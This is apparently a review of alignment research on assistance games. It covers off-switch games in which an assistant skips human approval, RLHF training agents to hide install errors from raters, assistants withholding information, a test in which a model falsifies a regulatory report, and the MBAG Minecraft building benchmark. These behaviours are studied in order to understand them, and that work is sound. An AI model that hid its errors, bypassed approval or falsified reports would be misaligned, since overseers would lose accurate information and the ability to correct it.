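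With p = 0.001, the second message reduces waiting from every case to one case in 500, but the assistant still asks about every decision in which an error would cause a large loss. In those rare cases, the actual payoffs are gains of 5,000 or 10,000 and losses of 10,000, while a mistake on A3 loses about 1.

Proposition 5.8 is the corresponding result for the human's messages. In some games, the assistant waits less when she has fewer messages to choose from. In the example, she sees one of four signals and the assistant sees one of five. A wrong action has a payoff of −30, while most right ones have a payoff of only 1. If she can send one bit, the assistant waits 40% of the time and the payoff is 1.3. If she can't, these fall to 20% and 1.

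But in the silent version of this game, the assistant never bypasses the human. When it does not wait, it switches itself off, because it cannot tell which of the small gains are safe to pursue. When the human can send it one bit, it acts without asking 20% of the time. Removing her messages therefore makes this assistant more cautious, even though it asks less. An assistant that waits less may be bypassing the human or giving up on the task, and only bypassing her threatens human control.

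### A human who does not read the request

In an optimal policy pair, the human works out what a request implies about the assistant's private information. Many people would not do this, so Garber and colleagues define an "unaware" human, who infers nothing from being asked. She approves the action if its average value, given only her own observation, is higher than that of not acting, and refuses if it is lower.

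Garber and colleagues consider the unaware human realistic because of research on "level-k" reasoning in games. A level-0 player moves at random, and higher-level players respond as well as they can to lower-level ones. A random assistant's moves carry no information, so a human who assumes she is facing one behaves exactly like the unaware human and counts as level 1. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason at level 1 or 2. These were games between people, though, and an overseer who deals with the same assistant every day might learn what its requests mean.

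Another reason to study the unaware human is that she makes the game easy to solve. Garber and colleagues proved that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof shows that a fast method would also quickly solve MAX-CUT, a standard hard problem in which one divides the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the corresponding off-switch game, each player sees one point. Acting is good if the two points are linked and very bad if they are the same point. The pair does best if the human approves only at points in one group and the assistant waits only at points in the other. An unaware human's answers do not depend on the assistant's strategy, so one can compute them first and then find the assistant's best response.

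When the human is unaware, giving the assistant more information still never lowers the payoff, because her fixed answers are part of its environment, but giving the human more information can lower it. Proposition 6.3 shows this with the following game, in which all six cases are equally likely.

| Human's row | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

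Suppose she can see only whether the row is 3. Rows 1 and 2 together average +1/4, so she approves unless the row is 3. The assistant waits on A and switches itself off on B, which avoids the loss of 3. The expected payoff is 1/2. If she can instead see the exact row, row 2 averages −1/2, so she refuses there and approves only on row 1. The assistant then waits on both A and B, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3.

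A human who drew the right inference from the request could keep the payoff at 1/2 with the better view, because she would know that the assistant asks only when it sees A, and that the action is then worth +2 in row 2. If the human is unaware of this, a well-meaning assistant has a reason to prefer that she see less.

Proposition 6.4 shows that the two surprising results about information also hold for an unaware human: the assistant may defer to her less when she learns more or when it learns less. The original examples prove this unchanged, since the human in them gives the same answers whether or not she infers anything from the request. Implicit messages therefore cannot be the cause of the results in those examples. The explanation based on which sets of cases the pair can act in covers both kinds of human.

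Tong's later model, in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), is mainly about the loss from not reading requests. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket that the floor operator cannot see. The grasp is worth −840 to her if the shelf is hazardous and +430 if it is sound. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grasp looks worth +49 on average, and she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

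If the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the grasp. Asking raises the pair's average payoff by 96 compared with never asking, even though the robot is only 50% sure that she is the kind of operator who would want the grasp stopped. In Tong's example, an operator who ignores the meaning of requests steps in only if her prior estimate of the chance of a hazard is above 34%. When requests have an agreed meaning, that estimate does not affect whether the robot should ask. So the failure occurs where hazards are uncommon enough for the operator to trust the robot by default.

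Tong's example depends on a restriction that the PO-OSG lacks. The robot can act or ask, but it cannot call off the grasp on its own. If it could, stopping would be better than going ahead, unless the other kind of operator valued the hazardous grasp at more than 840.

### Whether skipping approval is a failure

*The Oversight Game* (2025), a related model of when an AI should ask for help, cites the PO-OSG as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. Arguably, nothing has gone wrong in these games, because the assistant skips approval only when doing so raises the human's expected payoff. In the File Deletion Game, the human would agree in advance to let the assistant run legacy code, since this raises her payoff from 1 to 7/4.

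The rules of the game support this objection. The human can press the switch only after the assistant has chosen to wait, so the assistant never disobeys an order she has already given. When it runs legacy code without asking, it could just as well be using a standing permission, so "resisting shutdown" is a strong description of what it does.

Garber and colleagues anticipated the objection. One of their two replies is that understanding shutdown incentives is useful whether or not shutdown is desirable. This is reasonable, and it has a practical consequence. If well-meaning assistants sometimes skip approval, an overseer who catches an assistant doing so cannot conclude from that alone that its goals are bad.

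Their other reply is that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. It might be only the closest match to what she acts to maximise, and they cite work showing that common ways of specifying objectives cannot express some preferences. The PO-OSG itself cannot express a preference about being asked, because its payoff depends only on the state and on whether the action goes ahead.

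Suppose the human does mind being bypassed, and loses c each time the assistant bypasses her in the File Deletion Game. Running legacy code without asking is then worth 7/4 − c/2 overall. Once c exceeds 1, the assistant does better to discard legacy code and ask about modern code, which is worth 5/4. It no longer bypasses her, but it still doesn't always wait, because always waiting is worth only 1.

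The reply therefore shows that optimal play in the model can be wrong for a real person, but not that deferring to her would be right. The human in the model also decides by the payoff function. If something she values is missing from it and never affects her answers, asking her will not protect it. Deference helps if she would notice the problem when the request arrives, as people often do when they see a concrete plan. This is a good reason to want approval in practice, but it is not part of the theorem. The objection holds for the game as defined, and the result mainly shows that designers cannot rely on shared goals to produce deference. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi adapts the PO-OSG and builds corrigibility into the assistant's utilities instead.

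Garber and colleagues leave open how common such games are in practice and what happens when a learning algorithm fails to find an optimal policy pair. They suggest studying other solution concepts, including perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as possible given beliefs updated from the other's actions. That equilibrium would suit players who start with different beliefs about the world, or who never had the chance to agree on what a request means.

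Repeated play is another gap, and Tong has partial results on it. In the warehouse, a hazardous grasp topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so one accident is enough to teach the operator. The robot can teach her with less loss by asking even though it expects her to approve. In Tong's model she does not use the request in that round, but she treats later requests as warnings. Asking in this way beats never asking if the robot's probability that she would want the grasp stopped exceeds 0.12/γ, where γ is the discount factor. Tong does not compare asking with waiting for an accident, and the best policy over many rounds remains unknown.

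## Assistants that withhold information, December 2024

In the off-switch games of Garber and colleagues, chance determines what the human sees before the assistant acts, but many real assistants also influence what people see. For example, an agent controls which messages reach the log when it installs software, and a shopping agent controls which products appear on the screen. In 2024, Russell and several co-authors released two papers about assistants with this kind of control. One is about how RLHF can train an assistant to hide its errors from the people who rate it. The main result of the other is that even an assistant with the same goal as the human may do best to withhold information from her.

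### How RLHF can reward hidden errors

In RLHF, a person compares two runs of a system and picks the better one. Earlier theory assumed that she sees everything in both runs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where she sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened and judges each run by its expected value under that belief. The standard algorithm treats her judgements as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to produce runs that look good to her.

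In the paper's main example, an agent has installed the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. It can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with "2>/dev/null" added to the command, which discards any error messages.

| What happens after the drivers are in place | True value | What the log shows |
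|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | drivers only |
| CUDA installs | 11 | drivers and CUDA |
| CUDA fails with normal logging | −4 | drivers and an error |
| CUDA fails with errors discarded | −4 − r | drivers only |

Here r is the extra loss, zero or more, that the human attaches to a concealed failure. The first and last rows produce the same log. If she suspects with probability p_H that such a log conceals a failure, she values it at 1 − p_H(5 + r). A visible failure is worth −4 to her, so discarding errors looks better whenever

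p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, RLHF would stop rewarding the trick only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. With r = 0, she would have to be certain.

Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, r is 1 and her suspicion is 50%. Normal logging is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth 3.5. Discarding errors is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the system makes the human overestimate it more than she would the truly best policy, and so looks better than that policy.

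A suspicious human can cause the opposite problem, called "overjustification". In another example, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation leaves the log silent by default, but the agent can instead produce a long log that proves success. Success is worth 6, failure 0 and not trying 1, and reading the long log subtracts 1. The installation again succeeds half the time. If the human thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, a quiet installation looks worth 0.75 on average and one with the long log 2.5, so the agent produces the long log, even though the quiet installation is really worth 3. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the agent does best to skip the installation. Doing nothing also leaves the log silent, so it looks worth 5.5, though it is worth 1.

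Lang and colleagues prove the general theorem for cases where the state fully determines what the human sees. Their short proof starts from the fact that how good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the average amount by which the human overestimates it, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. If RLHF prefers a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy looks better but is worth less, so it must involve more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

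The failure depends on the human not knowing how the agent tends to behave. If she knew its exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, her errors would average out to zero, and a policy would look as good as it was. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

They also tested a partial remedy, telling the learning algorithm how the human forms her beliefs. In four small simulated settings where standard RLHF failed, the corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Only an average of the two values can be inferred from the human's comparisons. A reward function that gives a high value to success with discarded errors fits her choices as well as the true one, so more data of the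 same kind would not help.

Designers would also have to know the human's beliefs, which differ from person to person and are easy to shift. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the human's expectations about the features that matter to her, since nobody forms beliefs about the whole state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory based on a similar idea, but its guarantee fails if the assumed model does not cover the human's beliefs.

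### A game in which the assistant can hide things

The human in Lang's model only rates the system. As *RLHS* (2025) notes, the analysis leaves out what she does after the interaction and how the deception affects her then. An assistance game includes her later decisions, and an assistant that shares her goal has a reason to help her make them well. In December 2024, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues released *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, which asks whether such an assistant would ever interfere with what she sees. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2025.

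Their model is the partially observable assistance game, or POAG. It keeps the states, actions, transition rule, possible goals, shared reward and discount factor of CIRL, and adds three parts:

- a set of possible observations for the human;
- a set of possible observations for the assistant;
- a rule O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of each pair of observations from the new state s′ and the actions the two players have just taken.

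As before, only the human sees the goal θ, but the game does not assume that either player sees the state. Each player chooses actions based on its own past observations and actions. Because the observation rule depends on the assistant's action, the assistant can change what the human sees. Shah and colleagues' 2020 definition already allowed for partial observation, but they did not study its consequences. Partial observation makes the game more realistic, but it removes the shortcut that made CIRL easier to solve.

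An action is observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that, whatever the human does, has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives her a more informative observation. Much as in the off-switch work, the less informative observation is a blurred version of the other. Requiring equal effects excludes cases where the assistant withholds information because giving it would hinder the task. In the CUDA example, discarding errors would count if doing so did not itself lower the reward.

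The definition does not account for what the human already knows. If she has seen which version of Linux her computer runs, hiding it from her later still counts as interference, although she loses nothing. Emmons and colleagues accept this as a minor flaw because none of their examples depends on it.

The paper also avoids the word "deception". If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can treat the assistant as part of her environment and work out the probability of each state from what she has seen. Her beliefs are then calibrated, meaning that things she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain but does not mislead her. Suppose she knows that an agent always tries to install CUDA and always discards errors. If a log mentions only the drivers, she can infer that CUDA failed. She doesn't need to know the exact policy, as long as her initial probabilities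 over the possible policies are calibrated.

This word is reasonable for optimal policy pairs, in which each player responds as well as possible to the other, so the human must know enough about the assistant's policy. It fits less well for people who use real assistants, since they seldom know when a system leaves something out. It also fits poorly in some of the paper's own examples, where the human takes what she sees at face value.

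### Passing on what only the assistant knows

Emmons and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal policy pair contains no observation-interfering actions. When the assistant shows her everything, the human can work out what it would have hidden, disregard that information, and act as she would have without it, so the pair does no worse.

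They contrast this with RLHF in a small example. An assistant is about to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the payoff is 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors. This human uses the log to decide what to do next, whereas the rater in Lang's example uses it only to score the agent.

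The argument fails once the assistant has private information. In the paper's example, the human has asked for a list of the CUDA versions available to install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which are compatible. It can remove any versions from the list, so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible actions. Every action except removing nothing counts as interference. She then picks a version from the list. The payoff is 1 if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

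The assistant does best to remove every incompatible version. If three versions are available and one is compatible, a human picks the right one a third of the time from the full list and every time from the filtered list. Every optimal policy pair in this game requires the assistant to interfere (Proposition 4.4 of the paper). The human needs no special understanding of the assistant, because she can treat the filtered list as an ordinary list and choose anything on it.

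The assistant filters the list because it has no other way to tell her what it knows. Theorem 4.5 shows that if it can send her unlimited messages, there is an optimal policy pair in which it takes no interfering actions. In this example, it would show her the full list and tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. She could easily read a list of ten versions with notes on compatibility, but not a list of ten thousand search results, and few people would object to an assistant that left most of those results out.

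### Single actions and whole policies

In the CUDA result, the human does worse with the full list than with the filtered one. This seems to contradict a well-known theorem that more information can never lower the expected payoff of someone who decides alone, because she can always ignore it.

What the human learns from a filtered list depends on what she can infer from the assistant's policy. If the assistant removes versions 3 and 7 and she knows nothing about its reasons, she has less information than the full list would give her, because she can only conclude that some versions may be missing. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can also infer that every version left is compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. The full list, however, would show her which incompatible versions are available. Each list therefore gives her information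 that the other doesn't, so the theorem about single decision-makers does not rank them.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. An assistant interferes at the policy level if it could have followed another policy that has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human more information. Her information now includes what she can infer from the policy itself. Filtering the CUDA list interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

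A thermometer example also illustrates the difference between a single act and a policy. By default, the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside, and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and can replace the number with any other. Each replacement, considered alone, destroys information about the weather, but a policy of always showing the assistant's best estimate can tell the human more than the original number did.

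Every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level (Theorem 4.7). In the proof, the human again blurs the richer observation herself. Because a game has infinitely many policies, there could be an endless sequence of more informative alternatives. Emmons and colleagues therefore choose an optimal policy that minimizes her average uncertainty about the state, as measured by entropy. They show that such a policy always exists and that no equivalent policy can be more informative.

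Garber and colleagues had proved that information never hurts a pair with a common goal in off-switch games. The same holds in partially observable assistance games, provided one compares whole policies. The earlier proof relied on a theorem about games in which both players move once, at the same time. In a partially observable assistance game, the human sees the effects of the assistant's action before she moves, so the assistant can send her a message by hiding information. An assistant in the off-switch game likewise sends a message when it skips some requests for approval.

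The policy-level definition also has some odd results. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the human would show her this without changing anything, so an assistant that leaves the handle alone counts as interfering. Theorem 4.7 does not cover how people respond to a policy they do not know. A rule against assistants removing anything from a list would be simple to check, but in the CUDA game it would leave the human worse off unless the assistant could also explain what it knew.

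### Finding out what the human prefers

The assistant may also interfere to learn something. In the paper's example, the human has a computing job to run and can choose between two machines in a cluster. Each machine uses either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU machine, but only a little about whether a CPU is from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

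Suppose the user must choose between two CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. If she knows that both are CPU machines, the assistant learns only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a GPU machine, it learns from her choice whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs, which matters for later decisions.

Getting the machine she prefers is worth 1 for the first job and 10 for the later one. If the assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer the GPU or the CPU, and both jobs count in full, the average payoffs are as follows.

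| What the players do | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the true machines and she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one as a GPU machine and she picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the true machines and she uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the true machines and she can send it messages | 1 | 10 | 11 |

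The third row shows why this example does not conflict with Theorem 4.2, which applies because the assistant has no private information. The human and the assistant could agree that she picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, even though neither is a GPU machine. That would be optimal without interference, but people don't choose computers this way. Emmons and colleagues say that a human "acts naively" if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice does not affect the state. Proposition 5.2 states that in some games, every optimal policy pair has either a human who does not act naively or an assistant that interferes at the level of both policies and actions.

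Messages from the assistant to the human do not help in this case, because the human is the one with information to share. By Theorem 5.3, if both can send each other free messages, neither interference nor codes are needed.

This is the least convincing of the three reasons to interfere, since an assistant could just ask whether she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues reply that the assistant may have many decisions to make and that asking each time would be tiresome. But preferences in a POAG do not change, so one answer would cover all later choices between GPU and CPU. The disguise is useful only where questions are burdensome or people cannot answer them well. "Interference" also sounds most like a euphemism in this example, because a human who does not know the policy believes that she is choosing a GPU machine and gets something else.

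### Helping a human who makes mistakes

Interference can help even when neither player has private information, if the human makes errors. In the paper's last example, the human has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her either the full manual page ("man"), which gives the exact values, or a short summary ("tldr"), which identifies the better flag but not how much better it is. With the summary, she knows only that the better flag is worth 4 on average.

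She is Boltzmann-rational, and here a high β means a more rational human, the reverse of the convention in *The Off-Switch Game*. When the better option is worth g more than the other, she chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βg)). At β = 1 this gives:

| What she reads | Difference she sees | Chance of the better flag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
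| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two manual cases are equally likely, so the manual is worth about 3.86 and the summary about 3.93. The summary makes her slightly more careless when the difference is large and much more careful when it is small, and at β = 1 the second effect is bigger. Multiplying β by some number has the same effect on her choices as multiplying all the payoffs by it, so a similar example exists for any β above zero (Proposition 6.3).

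The gain is under 2% and depends on how error-prone she is; in this example, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that any human who chooses close enough to randomly does at least as well with the extra information, a result they find counterintuitive. Such a human's chance of choosing correctly rises almost in proportion to the difference she sees, and a correct choice is worth that difference, so her gain grows roughly with its square. The squares of 7 and 1 average 25, while the square of their average, 4, is 16, so she does better with the manual. A highly rational human does better with the summary, but the advantage shrinks to nothing as β grows. The summary is better for her because the manual only tells her how much better the better flag is; she would want the manual if it helped her tell which flag to choose.

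In Emmons and colleagues' summary example, the human reads both pages perfectly and makes mistakes only because she cares less when less is at stake. They introduce the example with the argument that people misread long documents, but their calculation does not include misreading. A model in which long texts directly caused mistakes would probably give assistants a stronger reason to shorten them. Extra messages would not remove the incentive to shorten texts, because the human already has all the information she needs and makes mistakes in using it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a human who can foresee her own mistake does best by misleading the assistant.

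### The product-choice experiment

When the human and the assistant both know something useful, hiding part of what the human sees has a drawback as well as a benefit. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute for only some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products. The human chooses among the rest using a Boltzmann rule based only on the attribute she can see, and she infers nothing from which products are missing.

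For a given number of products to hide, the assistant's best policy is to hide those with the lowest values of its own attribute, counting any value it cannot see as 0.5. The researchers ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting, varying the number of hidden products from zero to four, the number of the assistant's private observations from zero to five, and the human's β from 0.01 to 100.

For a perfectly rational human, the exact expected payoff when m products remain visible is the sum of two terms. The first is m/(m + 1), the average value of the best attribute she sees, and the second is the average of the assistant's estimates for those m products.

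| Assistant's private observations | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.333** | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| 1 | **1.333** | 1.331 | 1.292 | 1.229 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.333 | **1.352** | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.366 | **1.370** | 1.346 | 1.266 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.377 | **1.398** | 1.389 | 1.306 |
| 5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | **1.417** | **1.417** | 1.333 |

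When the assistant has no private observations, each product it hides lowers the payoff, as Theorem 4.2 would suggest. The more it learns, the more it should hide, but even an assistant that sees its attribute for all five products should leave the human at least two to choose from. Hiding four makes the choice for her, so her own knowledge goes unused. With full private information, the best policy raises the payoff by only about 6% over hiding nothing.

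The simulation slightly understates the incentive to hide products because the assistant must hide the same number every time. With one private observation, hiding a product in every round is not worthwhile. But an assistant that hid the product it could see when its attribute was below one third, and otherwise hid nothing, would earn about 1.344.

Human error has a larger effect. In the runs that varied β, which measures how rational the human is, the assistant had two private observations. When β is 0.01, the human picks almost at random from the products she sees. Hiding nothing earns about 1.00 and hiding four products earns about 1.21, so the assistant does best to make the choice itself, even though it knows less about the products than she does. The best number to hide falls as she becomes more rational, reaching one when she is perfectly rational.

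An assistant that relied on this calculation would leave less to people it judged less competent. That is optimal in the game, where the assistant knows β and shares the human's goal. But if it underestimated the human, it would hide products she could have judged well, and she would have no way of noticing. The experiment simulated one simple game, with no real people and no trained assistant, and Emmons and colleagues say other games may show different trends.

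### When the assistant has a different goal

The optimal assistant in these games hides information only for the human's benefit. Emmons and colleagues expect real assistants to withhold information for a mixture of good and bad reasons. Emmons's Berkeley thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, combines their results with the off-switch results and the RLHF failures in the framework of POAGs.

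An assistant whose goal differs from the human's can give her very little useful information. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied a game in which an AI sees a string of bits and sends a signal to a human who wants to guess them correctly. The AI wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. Several signalling schemes may serve this aim equally well. Even if the AI uses the one that is best for her, her expected score is at most one and a half times what she would get with no signal. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing. In the CUDA game, by contrast, the filtered list triples the human's chance of success when three versions are available and one is compatible. The two games are too different to compare these numbers directly, but a human who sees only a short list cannot tell from it whether the assistant shares her goal.

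One could instead test whether the assistant's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what graders reward. An assistant that leaves things out because this helps the user should have little reason to change its behaviour when those beliefs change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a language model that hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task. In one test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The belief had a small effect on how often an early reinforcement learning checkpoint falsified the report, but a large effect on a later checkpoint.

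## AssistanceZero and the Minecraft building game, April 2025

The assistance games described so far are small enough to solve by hand or with a short simulation. Earlier attempts to train assistants used games that were not much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues found that these games had around ten or fewer possible goals and took place in small two-dimensional grids, where the human wanted to collect things like lemons or gemstones. A critic could accept the theory and still doubt that this approach could train a useful assistant.

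In April 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero, a learning algorithm, and a building game based on Minecraft in which to test it. In an earlier workshop version, *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2024), Laidlaw had already concluded that assistance games are "more tractable than previously thought".

### The building game

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. At each timestep, a player can do nothing, move one step in any of six directions, place a block or break one.

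With 1,100 locations and ten block types, there are 11,000 ways to place a block and 1,100 ways to break one. The total is over 20,000 counting the actions for handing a block to the other player, which matter only in a version of the game where blocks are scarce. At any moment most actions are invalid, because players can reach only nearby locations and cannot break air.

The goal θ is a complete grid of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues took their goals from CraftAssist, a dataset of Minecraft houses built by people who were asked to make any house they liked. They shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept separate sets for training and testing. They estimated that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Real houses make up a tiny fraction of these and follow regular patterns, so watching someone build part of a house reveals something about the rest of it.

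The score depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid s into the goal. If the players' actions change the grid from s to s′, both receive

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block therefore earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would penalise progress, but its text gives these values.) The reward is the same whichever player places the block, and it does not penalise the human's effort. The assistant can raise the score only by getting blocks right sooner than the human would alone, or by building parts she would not reach before the episode ends at 1,500 timesteps. Rewards lose 5% of their value with each timestep of delay, so a reward 14 timesteps later counts for about half as much.

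Both players see the whole grid and each other's actions, but they cannot send messages. The assistant has no private information, so MBAG resembles the original 2016 games more than the partially observable ones of Garber and Emmons. The assistant needs little knowledge of the plan for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, but a lot for others, such as adding the final decorations.

Minecraft is too slow for this kind of training, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast and can connect to the real game when a person wants to play. They also released the code. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a later open-source demonstration that uses the same setup, with an assistant that learns from the player's actions.

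### Treating the human as part of the environment

The 2016 method has to consider every rule for assigning human actions to goals, which is infeasible with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the human's policy in advance. They build a model of how people play, π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action for a given grid and goal. They then look only for the assistant's best response to this model.

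Shah and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP. The human becomes part of the environment, like the weather, and her goal becomes a hidden part of the state. From the assistant's point of view, the probability of reaching the grid s′ after its own action a_R is

P(s′ | s, a_R, θ) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · p(s′ | s, a_H, a_R),

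where the sum runs over the human's possible actions and p contains the ordinary rules of the game.

In principle, the assistant can learn the goal using Bayes' rule. After each human action, it multiplies the probability of every goal by π_H(a_H | s, θ), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two houses are possible, both equally likely, and the first has stone where the second has a window. If the human model assigns probability 0.20 to the human placing stone there next when the goal is the first house, and 0.02 when it is the second, then seeing the human do so raises the probability of the first house from 50% to 91%. No computer could do this for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses one by one, so the assistant needs an approximation.

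An optimal policy pair can include a human who changes her behaviour to teach the assistant, as in the office-supplies example. If the human's policy is fixed, computing the assistant's best response cannot produce such a pair unless the modelled human already teaches. Any mistake in the human model also carries over to the assistant, because it interprets people's actions as if they came from the model.

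Another way to cope with so many goals is to leave them out of the training. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of the human's actions on her surroundings, which requires no model of her reward. These assistants could help in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in harder versions of the gridworld that Du and colleagues had used for a similar idea. Such an assistant can keep options open for the human, but it doesn't predict which house she wants, and most of the help available in MBAG depends on that prediction.

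### Why PPO learns to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO runs many copies of the game in parallel, records the results, and adjusts the policy in small steps to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It is model-free, meaning that the assistant never predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. For each episode, the simulator samples a house from the training set, and a fixed model that imitates recorded human play supplies the human's actions.

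PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the plan, so building is not the obstacle. When the plan was hidden, the PPO assistant with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier timesteps, built 0.0% of the house on average.

The early rewards explain much of this. If the assistant's block is correct with probability p, its expected immediate reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong. If it is right one time in ten, its average reward is −0.8 per block, compared with zero for doing nothing. PPO therefore trains the assistant to stop building long before it has learned to recognise a house. After that, the assistant has few examples from which to learn that some blocks are worth placing.

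The reward is also very noisy. It includes the results of the human's actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly. A sensible guess still loses a point when it is wrong, and hundreds of later actions affect the total that PPO uses to evaluate each choice. PPO has to learn both what the human is building and how to help from this total alone.

### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

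One way to reduce the noise is to count only the reward from blocks that the assistant places or breaks itself. Without this change, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their PPO assistants either only moved around or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. They used the change in their best PPO assistant, but warned in a footnote that it "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". An assistant trained this way may have an incentive to prevent the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

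Suppose one block is missing and either player could place it next. Under the shared reward, the assistant gets +1 whoever places it. If the assistant is rewarded only for its own actions, it gets +1 for placing the block and nothing if the human places it first, so it gains by preventing her from doing so. It would also gain from her mistakes. When she places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared rewards of −1 and +1 roughly cancel out, but the assistant's reward for its own action is +1.

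The PPO results show no sign of obstruction. With the changed reward, the human model still took 200 actions, and the pair finished slightly more of the house. However, these assistants could barely build, and a more capable one would have more ways to get in the human's way. The example is useful because the designers did not intend to change the assistant's goal. They changed the reward to make learning easier, which removed the property that was supposed to make an assistance game safe. AssistanceZero trains on the shared reward, so it does not need this change.

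### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act, and uses the predictions for planning. It builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of moves and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

AlphaZero can search because it has the rules of the game. Given a chess position and a move, it can calculate the next position, and at the end of the game it can determine who has won. In MBAG, the next grid depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant does not have access to. The assistant has only the mechanical rules, such as how breaking a block changes the grid.

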